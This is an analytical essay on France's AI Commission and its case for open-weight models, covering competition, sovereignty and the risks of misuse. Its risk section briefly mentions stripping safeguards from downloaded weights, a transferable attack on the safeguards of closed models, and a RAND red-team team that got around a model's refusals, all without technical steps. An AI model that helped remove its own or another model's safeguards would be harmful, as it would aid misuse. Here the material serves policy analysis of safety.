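# France's AI Commission and its case for open-source and open-weight AI models

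## The Commission and what it meant by open AI

The Artificial Intelligence Commission was a fifteen-member panel that advised the French government on AI between September 2023 and March 2024. Its report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), makes 25 recommendations on subjects such as training, public services, computing power, data and international governance. The fourth concerns openness, meaning how far developers let other people download, examine and change their AI models. The Commission wanted the state to support developers who do this. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about openness, partly because a developer cannot withdraw a model once other people have copies.

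### Mandate, members and method

Élisabeth Borne, then Prime Minister, set up the panel, initially called the "generative AI committee", on 19 September 2023. Her office asked it for concrete proposals within six months so that the government could adapt its 2018 national AI strategy (Hôtel de Matignon, 2023, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité*). The Commission handed its report to the President on 13 March 2024, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice by CASD, a French data centre for researchers.

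The Commission's co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist of innovation, and Anne Bouverot, chair of the board of the École normale supérieure. Of the thirteen other members, the most relevant to the question of openness are Yann LeCun, then vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta; Arthur Mensch, founder of the French model developer Mistral AI; Joëlle Barral, a scientific director at Google; Cédric O, a consultant and former secretary of state for digital affairs; Gaël Varoquaux, a computer science researcher; and Martin Tisné, co-founder of the Open Government Partnership. The others included a law professor, a trade union official and the head of the software company Dassault Systèmes.

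The members sat in a personal capacity and met in 23 plenary sessions, assisted by fifteen rapporteurs. They held about 600 hearings with experts and interested parties, and some 7,000 people contributed through a government consultation app. The members gave the text their "general approval", and it represents "a majority consensus", so readers cannot attribute any sentence to LeCun, Mensch or anyone else on the panel. Some members may have disliked the passage on openness.

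### What a developer can publish or keep

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time. In the Commission's example, a user types "France is a major", and the model gives a probability to each possible next word, such as "country", "player" or "leader". The model's weights are the numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using a very large body of text until the predictions improve.

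A developer can decide separately whether to publish a model's weights, the code that runs it, the code that trained it, the training data, and the documentation. A licence sets the legal terms on which other people may use whatever the developer publishes. Anyone who has the weights, the code that runs the model, and powerful enough computers can operate it without going through the developer. They can also change its behaviour by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

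But outsiders can learn little from the weights about how a model was made. The weights are a very long list of numbers, and the researchers who run the European Open Source AI Index, a public ranking of models by openness, call them "the most inscrutable component". To find out whether a model was trained on medical records, or mostly on English text, an outsider needs the training data or a good description of it.

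Specialists distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones, though journalists and companies often use the terms interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are available for public download. An open-source model also includes its other essential components, under terms that let people use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Experts still disagree about which components are essential, according to the report's glossary.

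### The gradient of openness

In section 1.9 of its report, the Commission asked whether AI should remain in the hands of a few players. It described a field that was becoming less open. Google researchers had published the paper behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI's founders had set out to advance open research, but by early 2024, according to the Commission, neither company still published its models openly. Meta and Mistral had chosen "a partial opening". In China, Alibaba and 01.AI still published their models, while Baidu had stopped. This account is now partly out of date, since OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

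The Commission compared AI with open source software, which has public code that anyone may use, inspect, modify or share. Most of the world's servers run on such software. The members argued that AI differs because it may carry serious risks and because its openness is a matter of degree, which they called a "gradient".

The Commission graded openness by what outsiders want to do with a system. To reuse it and pass it on, people need downloadable code and weights and a permissive licence. To inspect it or modify it properly, they also need the tools for modifying it and knowledge of the techniques and data used to train it. The Commission placed three models of the day on this scale in a footnote, and the table sets them beside the conditions in the main text.

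| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | The Commission's example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to download; "closed" | Use the developer's own products, if at all | PaLM 2 (Google) |
| Limited access through an interface for programmers (API) | Send requests and build services on the answers | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable model, licence with a limit | Run and adapt it, also commercially, except in services with more than 700 million users | Llama 2 (Meta) |
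| Code, weights and a permissive licence | Reuse and share it | None |
| All of this, with modification tools and knowledge of training methods and data | Inspect it and modify it properly | None |

The last two rows have no examples, although models near that end of the table existed. The BigScience research collaboration had published BLOOM in 2022 with its weights, data and code, under a licence that restricted some uses.

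A year earlier, Irene Solaiman of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had proposed a scale with six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open (Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which came out of a meeting at Columbia University, surveys several similar schemes. The Commission's version combines access with transparency. This makes it less clear than it looks, because a developer may publish weights but disclose almost nothing about the data, or document a model in detail but let nobody download it.

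The difference matters for the Commission's argument. New companies that want to build on an existing model need access to it, especially to its weights, and a usable licence. Auditors who want to explain a model's faults also need transparency. The Commission claimed both benefits for "open foundation models" and judged that they add no significant risk compared with closed ones, but it never specified how open a model must be to qualify. A release like Llama 2 provides most of the benefit to new companies but only some of the benefit to auditors.

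### Two stricter readings

Seven months later the Open Source Initiative, the standards body that has looked after the definition of open source software for almost three decades, did fix a point. Under its Open Source AI Definition, which it released on 28 October 2024, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. These are nearly the same four verbs that the Commission used. To make the freedoms real, a developer has to supply three things:

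- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item covers the origin, selection and labelling of all the training data, including where to get any data that is public or for sale. The same conditions apply to anything a company markets as "open source weights", so a developer cannot avoid them by labelling only part of the system.

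Some critics found even this too lenient because it does not require developers to release the training data itself, a gap that BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) says will need filling. The Initiative replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that the law often lets developers train on material they may not share, such as health records or copyrighted works, and that requiring all data to be public would shrink open source AI to a tiny niche.

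Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's older T5 passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Open Source Initiative stresses that these results were part of drafting the definition and are not certifications. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported that Meta immediately rejected the definition. Both companies that the Commission had credited with a partial opening had models that failed, so "partial" was an accurate description.

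The CNIL, France's data protection authority, offered a second reading in a July 2024 analysis, *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*, which cites Recommendation 4 and broadly shares its view of the benefits. According to the analysis, openness in AI generally means publishing a model and its weights, with or without the source code. The CNIL considered this insufficient for finding bias, one of the main purposes of openness, and distinguished three levels. With the model alone, outsiders can test for bias in specific cases. With the training data too, they can check whether the dataset is representative. If the developer has also documented how it built the dataset, they can look for bias in the collection, labelling and processing.

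The CNIL, France's privacy regulator, wanted developers to publish code, documentation and, where privacy and intellectual property allow, the training data or at least a detailed description of it. Its position on disclosure is close to the Open Source Initiative's, but the two differ on freedom of use. The CNIL regarded a licence that restricts a model to less risky fields as good practice, suggested that developers might collect the contact details of people who download a model, and accepted that some models perhaps should not be released at all. The Initiative's definition rules out limits on fields of use, so a French developer who followed the CNIL's advice to the letter could release a model that does not qualify as open source.

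European law adds a third threshold, lower than the other two. As the CNIL explains, the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model under a free and open licence as sufficiently transparent when its developer publishes the weights and information on its architecture and use. The training data need not be public, but the provider must provide a summary of its content.

Most prominent releases since then have been open-weight only. The British body OpenUK writes in *AI Openness* (2026) that Llama 2 was "never open source", and it describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot used to challenge the best frontier systems in 2026, as open-weight. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 but withheld the training data. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused it of "open-washing", though he granted that the model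 filled a gap for high-performance European models and helped with local control of data. In the Commission's terms, Mistral had provided for reuse but done much less for inspection. Fuller openness is possible, at least for smaller models such as the Chinese YuLan-Mini and the Swiss Apertus, which led the index in August 2026.

### Recommendation 4 and its price

The Commission's proposal is modest. Recommendation 4 calls for a strategy to support "the open AI ecosystem internationally" by backing the use and development of open systems and the capacity of third parties to inspect and evaluate them. The ministries for research and for the economy were to lead. The recommendation does not oblige companies to publish their weights, and the members wrote that being in favour of openness "does not mean opposing closed models". They expected open, partly open and closed systems to coexist, often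 within one product.

In their view, the ecosystem needed legal certainty, so that an individual contributor would not be liable for what a company did with a model. It also needed rich data and the components that no company would want to publish, but not a "protected garden". They recommended public support for work that takes little capital or does not interest private firms, such as fine-tuning models in rare languages. This recommendation did not include a publicly funded rival to the largest models.

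The cost table at the end of the report lists Recommendation 4 at zero euros over five years, in a plan of €27 billion. Three other recommendations are also listed at zero: social dialogue at work, the AI Act's transparency duties, and the monitoring of market concentration. All three concern rules and procedure, which suggests that the Commission also saw support for openness as a policy that civil servants could draw up without a new budget line.

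The table gives Recommendation 4 no budget, but the Commission proposed money for openness elsewhere, so the omission doesn't show that its members thought openness unimportant. Recommendation 24 sets aside €15 million for an evaluation ecosystem, which overlaps with the inspection half of Recommendation 4. The Commission also proposed an international fund of €500 million a year that would pay for free and open AI services, among other things. But Recommendation 4 also calls for datasets and rare-language models, which cost money to make. Because the table assigns it none, a ministry could do little about openness and still follow the plan.

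A larger figure would not have guaranteed funding either. The Commission proposed €5 billion of public investment a year. France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes, found that the state had planned a total of €1.1 billion for AI for 2023 to 2025 and had used 35 per cent of it by mid-2025 (*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025).

### The question in parliament

On 26 March 2024 the co-chairs appeared before OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. Its president, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, opened with the choices France would have to make, starting with whether to develop open or closed models. The record of the hearing, OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), contains no direct answer. Bouverot presented seven of the 25 recommendations as particularly important, and the one on openness was not among them.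 She mentioned open source later, when asked about computing power, as one alternative approach alongside shared capacity and more economical models.

Aghion came closer when, in a reply that had turned to competition policy, he listed the advantages of open source much as the report does: outsiders can evaluate models, users can adapt them to other languages, fewer developers have to train a model from scratch, and new companies can enter the market more easily. He did not say which degree of openness would bring these advantages, and nobody asked him. Senator Sylvie Vermeillet asked what legal framework open source would have under the AI Act, which the European Parliament had adopted on the day the Commission delivered its report. Bouverot answered that France should now apply the Act as simply as possible, and neither co-chair returned to open source.

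## Openness as a means to competition and sovereignty

The Commission feared that a few American companies would come to dominate AI, which it thought would harm competition and leave France less free to make its own choices. In the executive summary, it gave both economic and sovereignty reasons for wanting "a diversity of economic players", especially French and European ones. Open models do not serve the two aims equally well, and the Commission had better evidence that they help competition than that they help sovereignty.

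### The competition argument

The Commission never set this argument out in one place, but a reader can assemble it from the executive summary and the chapters on openness and market power:

1. One American company, Nvidia, dominates the design of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, with 80 per cent of the world market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft took 80 per cent of the growth in French spending on public cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet.
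2. The leading American model developers have ties to the same cloud companies: OpenAI to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. This funding could amount to a form of control even without formal ownership.
3. A new company that can download an existing model does not have to train its own, so open models lower the barriers to entry.
4. Supporting open models therefore helps to keep the market contestable, meaning that companies can enter and leave it at a bearable cost.

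The facts about concentration are sound, but the cloud figure needs qualifying. It is for 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, though the executive summary gives no date. It also measures the three companies' share of growth, not of the whole market. The Commission put the worldwide share of the three largest data-centre companies at two-thirds.

In its chapter on dominant positions, the Commission relied on competition law and did not include open models among its remedies. It wanted the European Union to extend the Digital Markets Act, which was written for online platforms, to the particular problems of AI, and regulators to consider potential entrants to a market as well as the companies that already hold it. The case for openness as a competition policy therefore depends on the claim about barriers to entry, which the Commission supported with three examples and one statistical study.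 The examples were MongoDB, Hugging Face and Confluent, which give software away and earn money in other ways. All three are based in the United States, although Hugging Face has French founders.

### What the start-up study measured

According to the Commission, countries that contribute more to open source create more and better start-ups. Its source was *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, 2023), which covers 207 countries from 2000 to 2016. The paper compares each country's number of commits, or changes to program code, on GitHub, the largest platform for open source software, with the number of technology companies founded there the following year, as recorded in the start-up database Crunchbase. It assigns each commit to the country listed in its author's user profile.

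In the version of the study in her dissertation, Wright reports that 1 per cent more commits was associated with 0.2 to 0.4 per cent more new IT companies, after controlling for income, population, internet use and education. The average country had about 24 such companies a year, so 10 per cent more commits would be associated with about half to one additional company. The claim about quality is based on investment and takeovers. One per cent more commits was associated with 0.4 to 0.8 per cent more venture finance by value and 0.1 to 0.3 per cent more acquisitions. An earlier working paper by Nagle and Greenstein (2020), also called *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, gave a wider range for new companies, 0.1 to 0.5 per cent.

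A country with many good programmers will have more open source activity and more start-ups, even if neither causes the other. To address this problem, the economists used instrumental variables, which are factors that should affect start-ups only by changing the amount of open source activity. One kind was an economic slowdown in a country with a skilled population, where programmers have time to spare. The other was a government policy in favour of open source software, which 64 countries adopted between 2000 and 2009. Both gave results in the same direction, and Wright and colleagues concluded that they "cannot reject a causal interpretation", which falls short of proof. Wright grants that none of the instruments is "a silver bullet". Some governments adopted open source policies partly to build up their local IT workforce, which could produce start-ups by other routes.

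The link between contributing to open-source software and creating companies was stronger in richer and better-educated countries, which is good news for France. The Commission reported the study's finding correctly but used a study of software to support a claim about models. Anyone with a laptop can contribute code, and people who do so gain skills, contacts and a public record of their work. A company that downloads weights trained by Meta gains a useful product but perhaps none of these benefits. The study is better evidence for helping French developers contribute to open projects, which Recommendation 4 also proposed, than for the idea that open foundation models will create companies.

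### The competition authority's narrower claim

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, began its own inquiry in February 2024, a month before the Commission reported, and published its opinion in June after hearing from Google, Microsoft and Mistral, among others. *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024) separates three activities that the Commission had treated together: training a foundation model, fine-tuning it, and running it for users (inference). Published weights can help competition in fine-tuning and inference. They do "little or nothing" for a company that wants to train its own foundation model, because it would also need the training code and data, among other things.

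This narrows the Commission's claim considerably. Open weights help a start-up that sells, say, a legal assistant built on somebody else's model, but they hardly help a company that wants to compete with OpenAI. Such a company still needs chips, which were in short supply from 2023, and specialist staff, whom the large technology companies can pay more. It also needs data, and its competitors include Google, which owns YouTube and agreed to pay $60 million a year for posts from the discussion site Reddit.

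A start-up that builds a legal assistant on a free model may still pay a cloud company such as Amazon each time a customer asks a question. Most digital services cost almost nothing to provide to one more user, but the Autorité de la concurrence points out that every answer from a generative model uses costly computing power. The large cloud companies also offer other developers' models in their marketplaces, and they attract start-ups with generous credits that can make it hard to leave. If many companies can offer the same open model, competition should push its price down towards the cost of running it, and much of that money goes to whoever owns the hardware. Open models may thus weaken the position of closed developers while increasing demand for Nvidia's chips, where the industry is most concentrated.

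The Autorité de la concurrence also listed open models among the risks to competition, because a developer's terms for using a model can lock users in. The Llama 2 licence, for example, sets a limit of 700 million users, which does not affect an ordinary start-up but excludes Meta's largest rivals.

### Interdependence instead of self-sufficiency

The Commission argued that sovereignty matters in AI because models are not neutral. It contrasted them with multiplication tables, which the Babylonians were the first to use and which nobody in France wants to replace with French ones. A French person will say that Clément Ader made the first aeroplane flight, while ChatGPT names the Wright brothers, and 93 per cent of the training data for GPT-3 came from English-language texts. The Commission also argued that organisations in fields such as defence and energy need to know how a model was trained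 and where it is weak before they can rely on it, and that money spent on foreign tools leaves the country. France already had a digital trade deficit of at least €22 billion in 2019.

The Commission rejected self-sufficiency, which it associated with Russia and China. It argued that France could not afford to control everything from chips to applications, that closing itself off would conflict with its values, and that waiting for European tools would mean losing the gains from AI in the meantime. The Commission preferred interdependence, "the right balance between total dependence (no sovereignty) and autarky (no dependence)". It wanted France to become strong in a few parts of the industry so that the country could deal with suppliers on equal terms.

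Open source has a small place in this plan. In the chapter on investment, the Commission named "the development of open source components" as one field in which France could specialise, along with AI that consumes less energy. In the chapter on computing, it asked European companies to promote open source alternatives to CUDA, the proprietary software that programmers use with Nvidia's chips. It did not claim that open models would make France sovereign, and its four pillars of sovereignty were funding, computing power, data and talent. It proposed €7.7 billion over five years for a European semiconductor industry, but no money for Recommendation 4.

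### What downloaded weights give a state or a company

Having a model's weights gives the user a good deal of independence. When a ministry uses a closed model, its requests go to servers that the supplier controls. The supplier can raise the price, change the model or end the service, and its own government can order it to do so. A ministry with a copy of the weights can run the model on its own machines, keep its data there, and train the model further on French legal texts. It can also use the same version for as long as it likes, because the developer cannot switch that copy off.

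Open-weight models only partly address the Commission's three concerns. Fine-tuning can teach a model about French institutions, but it builds on whatever the model learned in its original training. Local hosting protects sensitive data, but an army that wants to know how a model was trained needs documentation, and releasing that is a further step on the Commission's gradient of openness than releasing the weights. Downloading a free model adds nothing to France's import bill, but the chips needed to run it are mostly imported.

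Access to chips is the larger problem for sovereignty. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which is more memory than a dozen Nvidia H100 chips have combined. The Commission called computing power a control point because a government can detect it, count it and prohibit its use. It compared computing with electricity, saying that France need not generate all its own but that importing 80 per cent would be dangerous. It cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023, under which American cloud companies were to tell their government when foreign customers trained certain large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a French company running open weights on an American cloud would still be exposed to any similar order in the future.

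A downloaded model stays as it was at release, and it soon falls behind because the field moves fast. Users who want a better one depend on the developer's willingness to publish again, and Baidu had already stopped publishing when the Commission wrote its report.

### Chinese models and the question of origin

In 2024 the Commission mentioned Chinese open models in one sentence. By late 2026 Chinese companies were making many of the strongest open models, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Their success supports the argument that openness promotes competition, but complicates the argument that it promotes sovereignty.

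American companies such as Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have used Chinese open models in their products. The Commission had predicted roughly this outcome, with companies building products on models they had not paid to train and American developers of closed models facing new competition.

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers need not send any data to China, and no one in China can turn the model off. But the company's engineers adapt their products to that model, and they will probably want the next version from the same source. The model also reflects choices about training data in which the user had no say, which was the Commission's complaint about ChatGPT. Openness limits a foreign supplier's power over its users, but it also helps the supplier attract them. Whether open models make France more independent therefore depends partly on who makes them.

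### Mistral Large 4

The best French test so far is Mistral Large 4, which opened in public preview on 6 October 2026. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each fragment of text. For each fragment, it selects four of its 128 "experts", in addition to one that is always active. This saves computation, although the whole model must still fit in memory. Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) puts the number of chips at 3,800. In 2024 the Commission estimated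 that a company training a next-generation model would need the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Mistral used about four times as many chips, of a newer and faster type.

Before the release, Franzen reported that Mistral would probably publish the weights under a custom licence. The terms of such a licence can determine whether another company may sell services based on the model. The competition authority's warning about lock-in applies to a French developer as much as to Meta.

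Mistral published these percentage scores with the weights. FrontierCode tests whether a software project would accept the model's changes to its code, Terminal-Bench tests how well the model uses the command line, and the Cyber Index tests how well it finds and repairs security flaws.

| Open-weight model | Country | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 19.7 | 41 | 51 |
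| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 19.3 | 31 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 17.8 | 40 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 17.3 | 21 | 41 |
| Beam 1.0 | United States | 2.9 | 3 | 34 |

Mistral chose the tests and the rival models, and its lead in coding is narrow. In its summary, Mistral also claims first place in defensive security, but its own chart shows higher scores for DeepSeek's model and another Chinese model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. In blind comparisons of code, human graders preferred Mistral Large 4 to all three Chinese models in the table, but preferred the closed Claude Opus 5.5 to it 78 per cent of the time. Maier called the model "mid-pack" in his title. At the preview, Mistral had promised only the strongest open-weight AI outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026).

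With Mistral Large 4, a French hospital or ministry can now choose a European model that is competitive with the best open ones. Because the weights are open, its copy will keep working if Mistral raises its prices, changes its strategy or finds a foreign buyer. A closed French model would have left its users dependent on Mistral. But building the model took money, engineers and data centres, which roughly match the Commission's own list of pillars, and the chips came from Nvidia. The model fits the idea of interdependence fairly well, but it also shows how much of the industry France would still have to buy from abroad.

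### What the state did with the advice

French policy after the report focused mainly on computing power. In its interministerial AI plan of February 2025, the government identified 35 sites for data centres. At the Paris AI summit a few days later, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure, with large contributions from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. This followed the Commission's advice to make France a centre for computing, although foreign investors will own part of the infrastructure.

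Openness fared best in international policy. The Commission proposed an international fund of €500 million a year, separate from a new World AI Organization so that the body setting standards would not also award grants. The nearest equivalent is Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI that governments, charities and companies launched at the Paris summit. Martin Tisné, a member of the Commission, founded it. Current AI announced an initial $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The target is about the size of the Commission's proposal, but the initial sum would not have covered the proposed fund's first year.

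Recommendation 4 had much less visible effect. France does not appear to have published the strategy the recommendation called for. There was more progress on the part about inspection and evaluation. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, though this responds at least as directly to Recommendation 24. The audit court found in its November 2025 review that even funded measures moved slowly, and Recommendation 4, with no budget and two lead ministries, was in a weak position from the start.

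## Whether open models add risk

The Commission's economic case for openness would be hard to defend if a released model helped someone shut down a hospital or make a biological weapon. The Commission concluded that open models pose no significant risk beyond what closed models already pose. That was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence on early 2024 models, but the Commission gave little reason to expect it to hold for later ones.

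### The case for restricting release

A few months before the Commission reported, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out the objection in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Their argument concerns the control a developer gives up by releasing a model. It applies to every open-weight model, because they call a model open-source when anyone can download its architecture and weights.

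A company that runs a closed model can correct or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take the copies back or make anyone install a safer version, and people who want to exploit a flaw will keep the old one. Even a restricted release can put the weights beyond the developer's control. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and a week later somebody leaked them online.

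The developer also cannot see how people use the model on their own computers, whereas the operator of a closed service can read requests, close accounts and inspect customers' fine-tuning data. The developer of an open model cannot keep its safeguards in place either, because a person with the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. With more skill and data, the same person could add dangerous abilities. Tests before release may therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with the model.

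Supporters of open-source software usually answer such worries by arguing that openness helps defenders more than attackers because many people look for flaws. Seger and colleagues doubt that this will hold for very capable AI models. Researchers need a lot of time to understand a model's weaknesses and often have no simple fix for them, and a fix may never reach the products that other companies have built on the model.

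They accepted that openness had so far brought large net benefits, and judged that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. But they expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to release, "at least initially". They wanted developers to test what a model can do after someone modifies it, and to consider giving researchers and auditors controlled access instead of publishing the weights.

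### The Commission's reply

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission made a marginal-risk argument, although it did not use the term. The marginal risk of releasing a model is the additional harm people could do with it, compared with what they can already do using closed models, existing open models and ordinary tools such as search engines.

The members saw no evidence that open models posed greater biological or cyber threats than closed ones. They accepted that open models make disinformation cheaper and help people create sexual images of others without their consent. But they argued that restricting new models would not reduce these risks, because models already in wide circulation can be used for both. They added that people can also bypass the safeguards of closed models, and that openness helps outsiders evaluate models and make them more secure.

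The Commission's position on whether open models add risk varies across the report. In the introduction, it wrote that open access to increasingly powerful models "can be a cause for concern". At the start of section 1.9, it described a tension because openness "increases the risk of inappropriate or malicious use". On the next page it found no "significant additional risk", and in the summary above the section it promised benefits "without causing specific risks". People who read only the summary see the strongest claim, which the section does not support, since the Commission names disinformation and intimate images there as harms that open models make easier.

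The Commission is right that a closed model's safeguards can be weakened. It cited a Stanford policy brief on fine-tuning, which customers can do through the developer's own service. But a developer that monitors the service has a chance to notice and stop them, so even imperfect safeguards can make misuse slower and riskier for the person attempting it.

Researchers used the weights of open models to find a way around their safeguards, and the same method worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Seger and colleagues argue that this shows releasing one model can expose the weaknesses of others. The episode also supports the Commission's argument for outside scrutiny, because independent researchers found a fault in commercial products that the developers could then work on.

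### What the RAND study measured

For biological weapons, the Commission relied on an experiment by the American research organisation RAND, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The experiment tested whether a language model helps people plan a biological attack more than the internet alone does.

Twelve teams of three played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, in four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two models from summer 2023, which the researchers call LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

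Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers call the overall score viability. It is the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), so a plan that is weak in only one area scores lower than it would with an ordinary average. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37 instead of 2.88.

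| What the teams could use | Teams | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the teams without one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to base an effective attack on.

Mouton and colleagues did not compare open models with closed ones. All the teams with a model used it through the same kind of chat interface, and nobody altered any weights. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. Their scores therefore partly reflect its safeguards, which someone with the weights could remove. LLM B is better evidence for the Commission. Its users generally found it more forthcoming, and one team could "easily get around its safeguards", but LLM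 B's users still scored lower than the teams with only the internet.

The experiment was also small. The researchers' test statistic implies a margin of error of about one point either way, so the results are compatible with models making plans anything from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The choice of people seems to have mattered more than the model. An additional team with expertise in getting round safeguards scored highest, at 5.24, which the researchers attribute mainly to its careful reading of scientific papers. However, fewer experts scored this team's plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

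The Commission cited the experiment for the claim that generative AI does not make "physical, chemical or biological weapons" easier to produce than an online search does. That claim is broader than the result in two ways. Mouton and colleagues studied only biological weapons, and they tested only planning, which they expected to be simpler than the laboratory work. They also stressed that they had not measured how far the models of 2023 were from being dangerous, and they recommended monitoring future models.

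### Disinformation and cyberattacks

The Commission wrote that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70 per cent. Its source, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), models a propagandist's costs mathematically. The 70 per cent is the largest saving in the paper's main results, and it comes from having people check the output of a highly reliable language model instead of writing everything themselves. That figure does not compare open models with closed ones, so the Commission attributed to openness a saving that comes from language models in general.

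Musser's more relevant finding is that monitoring by the operators of closed models does little to raise a propagandist's costs when open models are available. This supports the Commission's claim that restricting one more model of the same quality would achieve little. It also means that earlier open releases had weakened the monitoring of closed services, which is what worries Seger and colleagues.

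The Commission's reasoning about intimate images holds for what existing models can do, because somebody who wants to make a fake nude photograph already has the software. But a new open model could add harm if it made such images more realistic or extended them to long videos, and the Commission did not consider such improvements.

The Commission cited no study on cyberattacks. It wrote in section 1.2 that nothing suggested AI would permanently change the balance between cybercriminals and defenders, provided that defenders adopt the technology. That condition is important because hospitals and town halls often take months to fix known faults in their systems.

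### Why old evidence may not cover new models

Suppose that 100 criminal groups want to write convincing scam emails and that 90 can already do so with existing models. If a new open model raises the number to 91, the marginal risk of its release comes from the one additional group.

Now suppose that the same model is also the first that can guide unskilled people through an attack on a water company. Only two of the groups had the skill before. That number rises to five if the developer keeps the model closed and monitors its use, and to 40 if it publishes the weights, so publishing adds 35 groups. A few months later a second developer publishes an equally capable model, which adds almost no groups because the first model is already available.

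Evidence that old capabilities add little risk is of little use in judging a new one. With marginal-risk reasoning, the total danger can also grow while each step looks harmless, because everyone compares their model only with the last one released. The Commission reasoned this way when it pointed to models already "widely distributed on the Internet", many of which were there because their developers had published them.

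*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, is the best-known defence of the marginal-risk approach, and it makes a more careful claim than the Commission did. It asks analysts to identify a threat, establish how serious it would be without open models, and then show what those models add and how well society could defend itself. It found existing research insufficient to determine the marginal risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar position in July 2024. It saw too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

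Both are good answers to anyone who claimed in 2024 that open models had already proved dangerous, but neither shows that the models were safe. The Commission began by saying there was no evidence that open models were more dangerous, and within two paragraphs concluded that they posed no significant additional risk.

French critics objected more broadly to the Commission's treatment of risk. In a counter-report, the campaign group Pause IA disputed the passage on open source and pointed out that the Commission had confused two open letters. In section 1.2, the Commission describes a declaration that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The mistake does not affect the argument about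 open models, but it suggests that the members had not looked closely at the position they were rejecting.

In a 2026 newsletter, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, the Paris-based French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) reported a joint warning by former AI advisers to Presidents Trump and Biden that AI now poses immediate risks to national security. The advisers also wrote that the United States must cooperate with China on the threat of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

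### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 adds

Researchers soon began to study the practical laboratory work that RAND had left out. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory was assessing how well GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks such as growing and separating cells.

Developers' assessments changed in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having "High" biological capability. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that such risks might arrive within two to three years, a forecast that Seger and colleagues quoted. These ratings reflect risks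 the companies could not rule out and do not prove that the models would have enabled an attack. But they reverse the burden of proof in the Commission's argument, because the developers no longer had good evidence that the models were harmless.

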